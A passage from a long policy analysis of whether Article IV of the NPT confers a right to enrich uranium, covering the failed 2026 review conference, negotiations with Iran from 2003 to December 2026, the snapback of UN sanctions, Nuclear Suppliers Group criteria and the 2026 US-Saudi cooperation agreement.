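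Some later paragraphs avoided the dispute by discussing fuel supply. *NPT 2026 Draft Outcome Document* (2026) is a machine-made and unverified comparison of the first two drafts, but the passages it quotes match those the Arms Control Association published separately. By its account, the zero draft recognised the contribution of the IAEA's bank of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, which eligible states can draw on, and Rev.1 added a similar reserve in Russia. Rev.1 also mentioned the transfer of nuclear technology to developing countries. A government could welcome the fuel bank and the technology transfer without accepting that the bank replaces enrichment at home or that the technology includes centrifuges.

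The committee could not agree on any recommendations and adopted only a procedural report. Viet then took Rev.2 to the full conference. Two sessions of comments there did not reach the end of the preamble, and Viet moved the talks behind closed doors.

Published accounts of the later drafts record no breakthrough on Article IV. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that the biggest changes between the first and last drafts were in the disarmament section. According to the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026), the last draft largely reaffirmed what the parties had agreed in 1995, 2000 and 2010. If the conference had adopted it, the enrichment question would probably have stayed where those earlier texts left it.

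### The paragraph about weapons

The most contested paragraph on the last day was about nuclear weapons and did not mention enrichment. It expressed serious concern about unresolved breaches of safeguards agreements, called for a prompt return to compliance and emphasised that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) reproduces it in full.

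Article II already forbids Iran to manufacture or acquire nuclear weapons, as it does every other non-nuclear-weapon state in the treaty. In the 2015 agreement, Iran also affirmed that it would never seek, develop or acquire them, which is almost the same wording as the 2026 text. But Iran made that pledge itself, in an agreement that also lifted sanctions. The 2026 wording would have been a judgement by the other parties, in a paragraph about non-compliance that named no other country. "Never" also goes further than the treaty, because a state that lawfully withdraws is no longer bound by Article II.

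*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) cites diplomats as saying that the United States insisted on a reference faulting Iran and that Iran refused to accept one. Iran also objected that the draft no longer criticised the American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded facilities. Viet could have put the draft to the conference and made the objectors identify themselves. He chose not to, and said afterwards that he wanted to stay neutral and that other sections also had problems.

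The American delegate said his government had been ready to join a consensus on Rev.4 and blamed Iran for the failure. He then proposed adopting the paragraphs on improving the review process as a separate decision. Japan supported this, but Russia and China opposed it, and China argued that the conference could not pick out one part of a package.

Governments treat a review conference's outcome document as a package, so any agreement about Article IV fails if they can't agree on the rest. The 2015 conference failed over a proposed meeting on a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction, and the 2022 conference failed over Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant. Neither dispute concerned enrichment, but either would have stopped the conference from adopting a sentence about it, even if governments had agreed on the wording. The next review conference is due in 2031.

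### The Secretary-General's "three point something"

On 1 December 2026 António Guterres, the outgoing UN Secretary-General, told a Reuters forum that the NPT lets countries enrich uranium to about 3% for civilian use, and that Iran should be able to do so if others could verify it, according to RIA Novosti's *Генсек ООН заявил, что Иран должен сохранить право на обогащение урана* (2026). At the Doha Forum a few days later he put the limit at "three point something percent".

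Guterres was trying to help end the war between the United States and Iran. In The Jerusalem Post's *Guterres says Iran-US war can end if Hormuz reopens*, he suggests that Iran could reopen the Strait of Hormuz, a major oil shipping route, if Washington accepted Iran's right to enrich uranium for civilian purposes. Many people took his remarks as support for Iran, because the United States wanted Iran to give up enrichment entirely.

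Iran rejected them anyway. Its mission in Vienna denied that there was any ceiling on enrichment and said that peaceful uses included 20% for making radioisotopes and more than 20% for naval propulsion, according to an Al Jazeera article reprinted by the Dominican Republic Post. The next day Iran said it was not for the Secretary-General to recognise its right or set an enrichment level, according to ABC Color's *Irán responde a Guterres que no le corresponde reconocer su derecho* (2026).

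Iran is right on both points. The UN Charter makes the Secretary-General the UN's chief administrator and lets him bring threats to peace before the Security Council, but it does not empower him to interpret treaties for their parties. He is also not the NPT's depositary, the official who keeps a treaty's original text and records who has joined. The American, British and Russian governments share that job, but it does not empower them to interpret the treaty either. Guterres also could not ask the International Court of Justice for an opinion himself.

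The figure of three point something percent probably came from the 3.67% cap in the 2015 agreement. It cannot be a general rule of the NPT, because plants in Germany and the Netherlands enrich uranium to about 5% and have exceeded that figure for decades without anyone complaining.

Iran's naval example is weaker than its general point, because submarine fuel can be lawful without being a "peaceful purpose" that Article IV protects.

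Iran had good reason to refuse even a favorable interpretation. If Iran had welcomed the Secretary-General's support for enrichment, it would have been harder to reject his ceiling on it, or to object when another UN official interpreted the treaty less favorably.

### Do governments prefer to leave the question open?

No government involved says it wants the meaning of Article IV to stay uncertain. Britain and Iran have both asked review conferences to endorse their own readings. But neither risked much by asking, because each could veto the other's text, whereas a court could rule against either of them.

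Defeat would deprive Iran of its legal argument for refusing to stop enriching. Many developing countries defend the right to enrich even when they distrust Iran's programme, and an adverse opinion would make that harder. A case would also bring Iran's record with inspectors before the judges, who might find that a right exists but that Iran has not met its conditions.

A ruling for Iran would harm the United States beyond its dispute with Iran, because Saudi Arabia, Turkey and any other state interested in enrichment could cite it. If the judges found that other states must respect the right to enrich, governments that impose sanctions or refuse to sell centrifuges might have to defend those policies against claims that they breach the NPT. A complete American victory would also be awkward, because a ruling that making fuel can never be peaceful would apply to Japan, Germany, the Netherlands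 and Brazil, and Washington does not want to close their plants.

The most likely ruling would adopt the permission reading, which has the best support in treaty law, and would disappoint both Iran and its opponents. Iran could no longer call all pressure to stop enriching illegal, and its opponents could no longer deny that the right exists. Neither side would gain much in practice, since Iran has enriched uranium and the United States has opposed it without a ruling.

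Developing countries without enrichment plants have their own reasons to be cautious about seeking a ruling. They can argue that the "fullest possible exchange" entitles them to more technology than suppliers offer. A court might well rule that it does not, or that suppliers may insist on stricter inspections in return. This may explain why the Non-Aligned Movement has never used its numbers in the General Assembly to ask for an opinion. Simpler explanations are that its members disagree about Iran, that most have no plans to enrich uranium, and that many may doubt that a non-binding opinion would change US policy.

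The incentives are therefore good evidence that governments can tolerate the uncertainty, but weaker evidence that they have chosen it. They also explain why consensus documents stay so close to the treaty's wording. Britain and Iran can both accept a reference to the "inalienable right" in conformity with Articles I and II, because Britain thinks the condition excludes any entitlement to enrich and Iran thinks the right includes enrichment. If a drafter added a sentence to settle which reading is correct, one of them would have to object.

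## How have Iran and the major powers bargained without agreeing on the right?

Governments negotiating with Iran over its centrifuges faced the same problem as the review conferences, because one side or the other would have rejected any statement about a right to enrich. They still reached several agreements, mostly by specifying what Iran would do without saying whether it was entitled to do it.

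### Secret work and a voluntary halt

In August 2002 an exile group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, announced that Iran was building a secret nuclear site at Natanz, which turned out to be an enrichment plant. Building it in secret did not in itself breach Iran's safeguards agreement, because the rules that then applied to Iran did not require it to give the IAEA a plant's design until 180 days before bringing in nuclear material.

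The breaches came out over the following year. Inspectors learned that Iran had imported uranium from China in 1991 without reporting it, and had tested centrifuges with uranium gas at a Tehran workshop, the Kalaye Electric Company, between 1999 and 2002. Even the permission reading of Article IV does not protect secret tests like these. In November 2003 the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported no evidence so far linking these activities to a weapons programme, but said that, given Iran's concealment, he would need time before he could conclude that Iran's nuclear programme was peaceful.

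Britain, France and Germany wanted enrichment to stop while the inspectors worked. Iran agreed to suspend it, first in Tehran in October 2003 and then more fully in Paris in November 2004. In the Paris Agreement, the Europeans recognised Iran's "rights under the NPT" without listing them, and accepted that the suspension was voluntary and not a legal obligation. Iran could therefore suspend enrichment without conceding that anyone could require it to. A draft resolution for the IAEA Board in August 2005 also called the suspension "voluntary, non-legally binding".

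The two sides could not agree on what should come next. Langenbach reports in a brief for the Nuclear Threat Initiative that the Europeans demanded "objective guarantees" against military misuse and urged Iran to give up enrichment eventually, while Iran cited Article IV. In March 2005 Iran offered to start with a few thousand centrifuges under close inspection. In August the Europeans offered trade, fuel and help with reactors in return for a binding promise not to make fuel. The parties would review that promise after ten years. Iran refused and restarted uranium conversion, the step before enrichment, at Isfahan.

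On 24 September 2005 the IAEA's Board found that Iran's "many failures and breaches" amounted to non-compliance under the clause of the agency's statute that provides for reporting to the Security Council. It also said that, because of Iran's concealment, there was no confidence that the programme was exclusively peaceful. According to Dawn's *Main points of IAEA resolution on Iran* (2005), the failures concerned reporting nuclear material and declaring the places where it was processed and stored.

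The Board passed the resolution by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions, according to the IAEA's *Board of Governors Vote Tally* (2005). The Iranian Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2005) responded that the split vote showed there was no international consensus, and blamed pressure from "certain powers". But the resolution, like the Board's finding of June 2025, was about safeguards and did not interpret Article IV.

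### How the Security Council overrode the question

The Board reported Iran to the Council in February 2006. Iran resumed enrichment, and in April it announced that a cascade of 164 centrifuges had enriched uranium to about 3.5%. In July, the Council adopted resolution 1696, which demanded that Iran suspend all enrichment and reprocessing. Iran kept enriching, and in December the Council imposed sanctions in resolution 1737. The Council added more sanctions in 2007, 2008 and 2010.

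Two articles of the UN Charter gave these orders their force. Under Article 25, UN members agree to carry out the Council's decisions. On the reading that treaty law best supports, Iran may enrich because no rule forbids it. A Council order to stop creates such a rule, and Article 25 obliges Iran to obey it, so Iran may not enrich while the order lasts. Article 103, which matters more for other states, puts a member's Charter obligations above its obligations under any other treaty. If Article IV of the NPT obliges those states to share technology with Iran or to leave its programme alone, a Council order to embargo the programme takes precedence.

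The International Court of Justice had already dealt with a similar clash in 1992. Libya claimed that a treaty on aircraft sabotage gave it the right to try two Lockerbie bombing suspects in its own courts, but the Council had ordered it to surrender them. The Court refused to issue an interim order protecting Libya's claim, because the duty to obey the Council prevailed for the time being. It did not decide whether Libya had the right.

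The Council avoided the question in the same way with Iran. It repeated Article IV's wording on the right of NPT parties to research, production and use of nuclear energy in the preambles to its resolutions. It based resolution 1696 on Article 40 of the UN Charter, which provides for temporary measures "without prejudice to the rights, claims, or position of the parties". It offered in resolution 1737 to suspend the sanctions for as long as Iran suspended enrichment. Russia and China, which defend a broad right to peaceful nuclear energy, could therefore vote for every round of sanctions.

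Iran called the orders unlawful. Article 25 covers decisions taken "in accordance with the present Charter", and Iran argued that a programme under inspection did not threaten the peace, so the Council had no power to act. This argument has some basis, because the Council used its powers over threats to the peace without expressly finding that Iran's programme was one. But no court has a general power to review the Council's decisions, and most governments treated the resolutions as binding. Iran also argued that the Council could not turn a voluntary suspension into a duty. That argument is weaker, because the Council may order a state to do something even if the state's earlier promise to do it was voluntary.

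The orders changed Iran's legal position much more than its conduct. Iran stopped applying the voluntary additional protocol. It built a second plant inside a mountain at Fordow, which Western leaders revealed in September 2009, a few days after Iran belatedly told the IAEA about it. In February 2010 it began enriching uranium to 20%. By November 2013 it had installed about 19,000 centrifuges.

In May 2010, Brazil and Turkey signed a declaration with Iran that recalled a right to the nuclear fuel cycle "including enrichment activities", the words Iran had wanted from others. In return, Iran would send 1,200 kilograms of low-enriched uranium to Turkey and receive fuel for a research reactor in Tehran. The declaration's language on the right did not ease the concerns of the United States and its allies about Iran's uranium, and they rejected the deal. Iran's stock had grown so much since they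 proposed a similar swap in 2009 that Iran would still have enough left for a bomb if it enriched the material further, and it intended to go on making 20% uranium. Three weeks later, the Security Council passed its heaviest sanctions on Iran, with Brazil and Turkey voting against.

### The interim deal of 2013

In November 2013 Iran reached an interim agreement in Geneva with the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and Germany. For six months, which the parties later extended, Iran would not enrich above 5% or add centrifuges, and would dilute or convert its 20% uranium. In return, the powers would ease some sanctions.

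Two adjacent sentences in the preamble mattered most for the disputed right. The first says that a final settlement would let Iran "fully enjoy its right to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes" under the NPT, in conformity with its obligations. The second says that the settlement would involve a "mutually defined enrichment programme" with practical limits, but does not call enrichment a right.

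Within hours, each side described the text differently to its own public. President Hassan Rouhani told Iranians that the powers had accepted their right to enrich uranium on their own soil. US Secretary of State John Kerry said that the agreement did not recognise such a right, whatever anyone said about it. Russia had also joined the agreement, and its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, sided with Rouhani.

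The wording fits both accounts. Iran could argue that enrichment must be part of its right, because the text describes a settlement in which Iran fully enjoys that right and also enriches. The United States could answer that the parties must define the programme together, so Iran needs their consent, which it would not need to exercise a right that others must respect. Read strictly, the text recognised no right to enrich, as Kerry said. But he had accepted that a final agreement would include enrichment in Iran, which the Security Council had been ordering Iran to stop for seven years. That concession probably mattered more to Rouhani than explicit recognition of a right to enrich.

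### Numbers in place of a principle

The final deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) of July 2015, is over 100 pages long and does not say that Iran has a right to enrich. It consists largely of quantities and dates, under the heading of "voluntary measures".

| Subject | Limit | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment level | 3.67% uranium-235 | 15 years |
| Stock of enriched uranium | 300 kg, weighed as uranium hexafluoride | 15 years |
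| Centrifuges enriching uranium | 5,060 of the oldest type, all at Natanz | 10 years |
| Enrichment at Fordow | None | 15 years |
| Centrifuge rotors and bellows | IAEA surveillance of production and stocks | 20 years |
| Uranium ore concentrate | IAEA monitoring | 25 years |

The main figures were based on how long American officials wanted Iran to need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, about 28 kilograms. They wanted this to take at least a year. The permitted stock contained about 203 kilograms of uranium, which would have yielded only 7.6 kilograms enriched to 90%, so Iran would have had to enrich the rest from natural uranium. Producing all 28 kilograms this way would have taken about 4,400 separative work units, if the plant left 0.3% uranium-235 in the waste. The 5,060 permitted centrifuges, at roughly 0.9 units a year each, would have needed a little under a year.

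The limit on the stockpile mattered as much as the limit on centrifuges. With several tonnes of 3.67% uranium, the same 5,060 centrifuges could have produced enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb in about five months. The roughly 10,000 that Iran was running in 2013 could have done so in eleven weeks, close to American officials' estimate at the time of two to three months. Negotiators could trade one limit against the other without mentioning Article IV. Governments could regard the result as Iranian self-restraint if they thought Iran had a full right to enrich, or as limited tolerance of enrichment if they thought it had none.

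The parties also agreed that the deal's provisions should not set precedents for other states, for principles of international law or for "rights and obligations under the NPT". The Council repeated this in resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal. Saudi Arabia therefore could not cite Iran's centrifuges as proof of its own right to enrich, and other states could not tell Brazil that the NPT now capped enrichment at 3.67%. If António Guterres took his figure of "three point something percent" from the deal, he overlooked this clause.

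The deal addressed the principle in one place, providing that after the limits expired, the parties would treat Iran's programme "in the same manner" as that of any other non-nuclear-weapon state in the NPT. Iran could take this as confirmation that the limits only temporarily restricted a right it still held. To critics in Washington, it meant that an adversary could one day run a commercial-scale plant with everyone's agreement. Time limits had made the compromise possible by postponing the dispute, but only until they expired, and the cap on operating centrifuges would have started to lift in January 2026.

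While the deal lasted, the IAEA reported that Iran was keeping to it. Before the American withdrawal, its inspectors never found uranium enriched above 3.67% or a stock above 300 kilograms. Iran twice exceeded a separate 130-tonne limit on heavy water, by less than a tonne each time, and exported some to get back under it. In December 2015 the agency had reported that Iran ran a co-ordinated programme of weapons-related work before the end of 2003 and that some of this work continued later, but it found no credible signs of any after 2009.

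President Donald Trump took the United States out of the deal on 8 May 2018. The next day the IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, said that Iran was carrying out its nuclear commitments. Trump objected mainly to the deal's terms, complaining that its limits expired and that it did nothing about Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups abroad. Two weeks later his secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, demanded that Iran stop enriching altogether.

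### From withdrawal to the return of UN sanctions

Iran stayed within the limits for another year and then began to exceed them one at a time. It cited a paragraph in the deal that said Iran would treat renewed sanctions as grounds to stop meeting its commitments. In 2019 it passed the 300-kilogram limit and the 3.67% cap. In April 2021, after an explosion at Natanz that it blamed on Israel, it began enriching to 60%. It also withdrew much of the inspectors' extra access. Negotiators in Vienna failed to revive the deal in 2021 and 2022.

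Iran and the United States began new talks in April 2025, mostly by passing messages through Oman. Trump's envoy, Steve Witkoff, first suggested that Iran might keep enriching to 3.67%, then said the next day that it must stop. By May he was ruling out even 1% of its enrichment capacity. Abbas Araghchi, Iran's foreign minister, answered that a deal was within reach if Washington wanted Iran to have no nuclear weapons, but not if it wanted Iran to give up enrichment.

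The IAEA Board again found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025. Israel attacked Iran the next day, two days before the sixth round of talks was due, and the United States bombed Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan on 22 June. The strikes halted Iran's enrichment, and Iran then barred inspectors from the bombed sites, according to Al-Monitor's *US enrichment stance unclear as Vance urges 'meaningful' Iran cuts* (2026). As a result, nobody outside Iran has been able to verify what remains of its roughly 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

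Britain, France and Germany then used a procedure in resolution 2231 that diplomats call snapback. Any participant in the deal could notify the Council of what it believed was a significant failure to meet commitments under the deal. The old sanctions would then return unless the Council voted within 30 days to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could therefore bring the sanctions back by vetoing that resolution, which reversed the usual effect of the veto.

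The Europeans gave notice on 28 August 2025. On 19 September a resolution to continue sanctions relief failed with 4 of 15 votes, and a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay failed with the same number a week later. In the Western view, the earlier resolutions, including the order to suspend enrichment, came back into force on 28 September.

Iran, Russia and China argue that the Europeans could not invoke the deal's dispute procedure against Iran, because they had skipped steps in it and had not delivered the economic benefits they promised. Russia had used a similar argument against the United States in 2020, when it quoted the International Court of Justice's 1971 opinion that a party which does not fulfil its own obligations cannot keep the rights that go with them. Thirteen of the Security Council's fifteen members rejected the American attempt to invoke the procedure that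 year, chiefly because the United States had left the deal. On 18 October 2025, the date set for resolution 2231 to expire, Iran, Russia and China declared that the resolution had ended.

The Europeans have the better case under the resolution's wording. Unlike the United States in 2020, they had never left the deal, and the resolution requires only that a participant believe there has been serious non-performance. Before the strikes of June 2025, Iran had been enriching to more than sixteen times the agreed level. The complaint about the Europeans' own performance is politically fair, since their trade with Iran collapsed after 2018, but the resolution does not require a participant to have met its own commitments before giving notice.

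If the Security Council's order to suspend enrichment is in force, Iran must comply even if Article IV protects a right to enrich. If the order is not in force, Iran's obligations depend again on the disputed meaning of the treaty. No court has authority to settle either question, so each government applies the resolutions it recognises.

### The war and the June memorandum

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, on a much larger scale, and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at American bases and closed the Strait of Hormuz. A ceasefire followed on 8 April, according to Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026).

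By June the two sides had a draft agreement, mediated mainly by Pakistan, but were already describing it differently. Iran's state news agency said that in the final talks Iran would press its right to enrich and to keep its enriched uranium. The Israeli prime minister's office said Trump had promised that any agreement would remove that uranium, according to AFP's *Iran insists on nuclear enrichment under any deal with US*.

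The memorandum that Presidents Trump and Masoud Pezeshkian signed on 18 June adopts neither version. In paragraph 8, as printed in AFP's *US releases text of US-Iran memorandum of understanding* (2026), Iran reaffirms that it will not procure or develop nuclear weapons. On enrichment, the two governments agreed only "to discuss the issue" as part of a final deal. This settles less than the parties did in 2013, when they agreed that a settlement would include an enrichment programme. The text Iran published matches the American one on this point, according to China Daily's *Iran's official news agency releases full text of US-Iran MoU* (2026).

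The parties were more definite about the existing stock. At a minimum, Iran would dilute it on site under IAEA supervision. A senior American official called this a commitment to destroy the "nuclear dust", according to The Express Tribune's *What's in the MOU* (2026). But the memorandum does not specify how far Iran must dilute the uranium. Diluting 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% down to 3.67% with natural uranium would produce about 8,800 kilograms, over forty times what Iran could hold under the 2015 deal. The diluted uranium would be much harder to use in a weapon, but the parties would still have to decide in a final agreement where it would go.

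Iran agreed in paragraph 9 to maintain the "status quo" of its nuclear programme during the talks. Since the strikes had already stopped its enrichment, this amounted to a suspension, though it was not called one, much as in 2004. The United States promised in paragraph 7 to end all sanctions, including the Security Council resolutions, on a schedule to be agreed in the final deal. That promise is in tension with Iran's claim that those resolutions no longer exist. Washington also could not keep it alone, so the two governments planned to have the Council endorse the final deal in a binding resolution.

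The talks hardly reached any of this. The memorandum was ambiguous about shipping routes, and the two sides soon clashed over them, according to Xinhua's *As 60-day deadline for peace deal expires, U.S., Iran further apart* (2026). Iran wanted ships to use a lane on its own side of the strait, while the United States backed one off Oman. After Iran attacked vessels in the Omani lane, the United States bombed Iran for more than ten days in a row, Iran hit American bases and closed the strait, and Washington restored its naval blockade. The 60 days set aside for a final deal ran out on 17 August.

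### Where the two sides stand

American demands on enrichment have varied since then. In August, Jumaa Mohammed, a politics professor at Tikrit University, told Xinhua that Washington wanted Iran to dismantle all its enrichment facilities, and that Iran would only freeze its activities in return for sanctions relief. In October, Vice President JD Vance asked for something "meaningful" on enrichment capacity. Reuters' *Vance says Iran must cut enrichment to end war* (2026) quotes him as refusing to "trade words for actions". Cutting enrichment is a weaker demand than ending it, so Al-Monitor asked whether the administration had dropped its earlier demand for zero enrichment or Vance was describing only a first step.

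In November the demand was stricter again. Washington wanted written guarantees that Iran would eliminate its enriched stock and not resume enrichment, according to an Al Arabiya report cited in webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026). If that is accurate, the demand would rule out even a small enrichment program and reverse Trump's statement in May that Iran could enrich after a moratorium.

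Iran's public position has been steadier. Its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said in October that it would not abandon enrichment "in any way" or hand over its uranium. Reuters' *Iran will not abandon uranium enrichment or hand over its uranium* (2026) adds that Iranian officials have been willing to dilute the most highly enriched part of it. In November a Foreign Ministry spokesman, Esmail Baghaei, again based the right to enrich on the NPT, according to the Egyptian news site Vetogate (2026). Araghchi was more flexible, telling an Iranian newspaper that a fair formula on enrichment was possible within a broader agreement, but he ruled out sending the 60% uranium abroad.

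Iran's refusal to export its uranium has little to do with Article IV, which does not address where a state keeps its stock. Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia in December 2015 without giving up any claim to enrich. The stock's value as a bargaining chip has changed since then, after one abandoned agreement and two rounds of attacks.

The two sides also disagree about who should act first. According to the Chinese news site Ifeng (2026), Araghchi considers the June memorandum no longer valid but says the American commitments in it still stand. Under his plan, the United States would carry out those commitments, then Iran would reopen the strait, and talks on a final agreement would begin only after that. Vance wants Iran to act on enrichment before he gives anything in return.

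By December 2026 neither the United States nor Iran appeared to be in a hurry to reach a deal. On 12 November Trump said that he did not need one and had told Vance to focus on crime and corruption in American cities, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026). Vance had earlier sent a letter proposing direct talks, but Araghchi replied that Iran saw no need to meet at that stage. Qatar and Pakistan were still carrying messages between the two governments. In an interview reported on 6 December, Araghchi said that the path of diplomacy was "not closed", but that the United States must first either meet seven Iranian demands or take steps to build confidence.

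The IAEA has less information than it had in 2003. On 13 November it reported regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where it believes Iran stores its uranium enriched to 20% and 60%, and asked for urgent access. It also asked for the design of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had announced in June 2025. Inspectors had planned to visit the plant on the day Israel attacked, and still do not know whether it survived.

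### How much did the disagreement over the right matter?

The attempts to restrain Iran failed for different reasons, and the right to enrich was not equally important in all of them.

| Attempt | What happened to it | Part played by the dispute over the right |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary suspension, 2003–2005 | The Europeans wanted it to last, and Iran restarted conversion | Large |
| 2015 deal | The United States left while Iran was complying | Indirect, through the expiry dates |
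| Talks of April–June 2025 | Deadlock over zero enrichment, then an Israeli attack | Large in the deadlock, small in the decision to attack |
| June 2026 memorandum | Fighting resumed over shipping lanes | Almost none |

The agreements of 2013 and 2015 are the best evidence that governments can make a deal without agreeing on the law. The United States accepted limited enrichment in both, whereas the negotiations in 2005 and 2025 stalled when Western governments asked for none. A limit is easier to negotiate than a ban because negotiators can settle on a number of centrifuges between 5,000 and 19,000, but there is no compromise between some enrichment and none. Iran's leaders have also told their public for over twenty years that enrichment is a national right, which makes zero much harder for them to accept than a very small programme.

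Four or five cases cannot prove the point, however, and other factors also differed between them. Iran's secret work had only just come to light in 2005, and by 2025 Iran had a stock of uranium enriched close to weapons grade, with no obvious civilian use. Western governments might have insisted on zero enrichment in those years because they trusted Iran less, not because they had changed their minds about the treaty. An agreement on Article IV also would not meet the United States' demand that Iran stop supporting allied groups in Lebanon, Yemen and Iraq, or Israel's demand that Iran's missile infrastructure be dismantled.

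A shared reading of the NPT would not have removed the main obstacles in December 2026. If Washington had accepted that safeguarded, peaceful enrichment is lawful, Iran would still have failed the safeguards condition, because it had kept inspectors away from its bombed sites for more than a year. The United States could also still have pointed to the Security Council's order. If Iran had accepted that it has no right to enrich, it would still have had its uranium and engineers, and it would still have recently been bombed. All of these gave it reasons to keep the option of a weapon open, and it could have left the treaty on three months' notice.

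Araghchi attributes the deadlock mostly to a lack of trust. He told the Iranian newspaper that fighting resumed 15 days after the June agreement, and asked what use there was in another agreement that might last two months. Washington similarly doubts Iran's promises, and Vance also says he does not know who in Tehran has the authority to make them. Recognizing a right to enrich would do little to reduce either side's doubts. Inspectors could reduce American doubts by accounting for the uranium, but Iran has no comparable way to check that the United States will keep sanctions off or refrain from another attack.

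## How have nuclear suppliers limited enrichment without a ruling?

For most governments that considered enriching uranium, the main obstacle was that nobody would sell them the technology. Few faced sanctions or air strikes as Iran did. The countries that have centrifuges restrict exports of them by agreement, and the United States attaches conditions to the reactors and fuel it sells. Neither practice depends on a particular reading of Article IV, since the treaty does not clearly oblige anyone to supply an enrichment plant.

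### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

India made the plutonium for its 1974 explosion in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters decided they needed stricter rules than the NPT's, which only require safeguards on nuclear exports, and began meeting in London. According to Goodman, they published their first guidelines in 1977. An older body, the Zangger Committee, had already listed the equipment that triggers safeguards under Article III. The new group, now called the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), also asked its members to show restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants, even to buyers that accepted safeguards. Its members included France, which did not join the NPT until 1992.

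The NSG has 48 members and decides by consensus. Its guidelines are not legally binding, and each member applies them through its own export licences. The guidelines also cover dual-use goods, such as special steels and vacuum pumps, which have ordinary industrial uses but go into centrifuge plants too.

In 2004 President George W. Bush asked the Nuclear Suppliers Group to refuse enrichment equipment to any country that did not already have a full-scale, working plant. That would have permanently shut out many of the group's own members. The members argued over alternatives until 2011, when they adopted a list of criteria instead of a ban. A buyer must belong to the NPT and comply with it fully, have no safeguards breach pending before the IAEA Board, and run effective export controls of its own. It must also promise the supplier not to use the plant for explosives and to keep it under safeguards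 permanently. Even then, suppliers should try to sell sealed equipment without the knowledge needed to copy it.

The most disputed criterion concerned the additional protocol, which allows wider inspections. Argentina and Brazil both enrich uranium and belong to the NSG, but neither has accepted the protocol, and either could have blocked a consensus. Since 1991 they have run a joint agency through which each country's inspectors check the other's nuclear material. The guidelines therefore allow an alternative. According to the Arms Control Association (2026), a buyer without the protocol can qualify if, "pending this", it applies suitable safeguards agreements with the IAEA, including a regional accounting arrangement. "Pending this" suggests a temporary exception, but fifteen years later both countries still rely on it.

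These criteria resemble the conditional reading of Article IV, but they bind only sellers. A country that fails them can still build centrifuges by itself without breaking any NSG rule.

### American consent

Under Section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act, American companies cannot export reactors or fuel to a country until it has signed a cooperation agreement that meets nine conditions. One condition requires the country to get US consent before enriching or reprocessing any material that the United States supplied or that American equipment produced. This condition does not cover uranium from other sources that the country enriches in centrifuges it built itself. But a country that relies on American reactor technology would risk losing access to that technology if it enriched such uranium without US consent.

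The United Arab Emirates accepted a much broader restriction in 2009, when it promised to have no enrichment or reprocessing on its territory. Members of Congress call this the "gold standard". The Emirates has since bought four reactors from South Korea, so giving up enrichment did not prevent it from getting nuclear power.

The Emirates did insist on some protection. A minute attached to the agreement provides that its terms will be no less favourable than those in any US cooperation agreement with another non-nuclear-weapon state in the Middle East. If a neighbour gets better terms, the Emirates can ask Washington to discuss an amendment, but the clause does not release them automatically. Sokolski reports that the Emirates threatened to renegotiate after President Obama allowed Iran to go on enriching. The clause did not clearly apply then, because the 2015 deal with Iran was not an American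 cooperation agreement, but a cooperation agreement with Saudi Arabia would fall under it.

### The Saudi agreement

The US and Saudi energy ministers signed such an agreement in July 2026, and President Trump sent it to Congress on 24 August. It takes effect after 90 days of congressional session unless Congress passes a resolution to block it, which Trump could veto. On 3 December, AGSI expected it to come into force later that month, before the new Democratic majorities take their seats (*Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, 2026). Trump has said the agreement is "totally subject" to Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel. The text contains no such condition, and the Saudis have not responded to the demand, according to Davenport's *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (2026).

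The agreement neither recognises a Saudi right to enrich nor requires the kingdom to renounce enrichment. The two governments will first spend two years studying whether enrichment there makes commercial sense. If they then agree in writing, Saudi Arabia could enrich uranium covered by the agreement to 5%, and to as much as 20% after a second study. The United States would not share centrifuge designs. Press reports describe a "black box", a plant that Americans would build and run and that Saudi staff could not enter. The Wall Street Journal also reported that if the study finds against enrichment, Saudi Arabia could pursue it alone or with another supplier after ten years. That term may be in one of two confidential letters accompanying the agreement.

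The Arms Control Association accepts the permission reading, that Saudi Arabia may lawfully enrich uranium under safeguards, but opposes American help. The United States has never transferred enrichment technology to a non-nuclear-weapon state. Saudi leaders have said they would acquire a nuclear bomb if Iran did, and Saudi Arabia has refused the additional protocol.

In place of the protocol, the two governments negotiated a bilateral safeguards agreement, which the IAEA would carry out. Inspectors could visit a covered site on 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they were already there. But the agreement covers only sites where the two countries work together, and an operator who wanted to hide a centrifuge plant would be unlikely to put it at one of them. The Arms Control Association's *Nonproliferation Risks of the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) objects that inspectors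 would have no right to follow up evidence of secret work elsewhere, which is the main purpose of the protocol.

The agreement also fits poorly with the NSG's 2011 criteria. The United States could argue that the bilateral arrangement is a suitable safeguards agreement, because the IAEA Board must approve it before co-operation starts. But Saudi Arabia does not belong to a regional accounting system, and it has shown no sign of treating the arrangement as a step towards the protocol. The administration's unclassified assessment to Congress does not discuss the problem.

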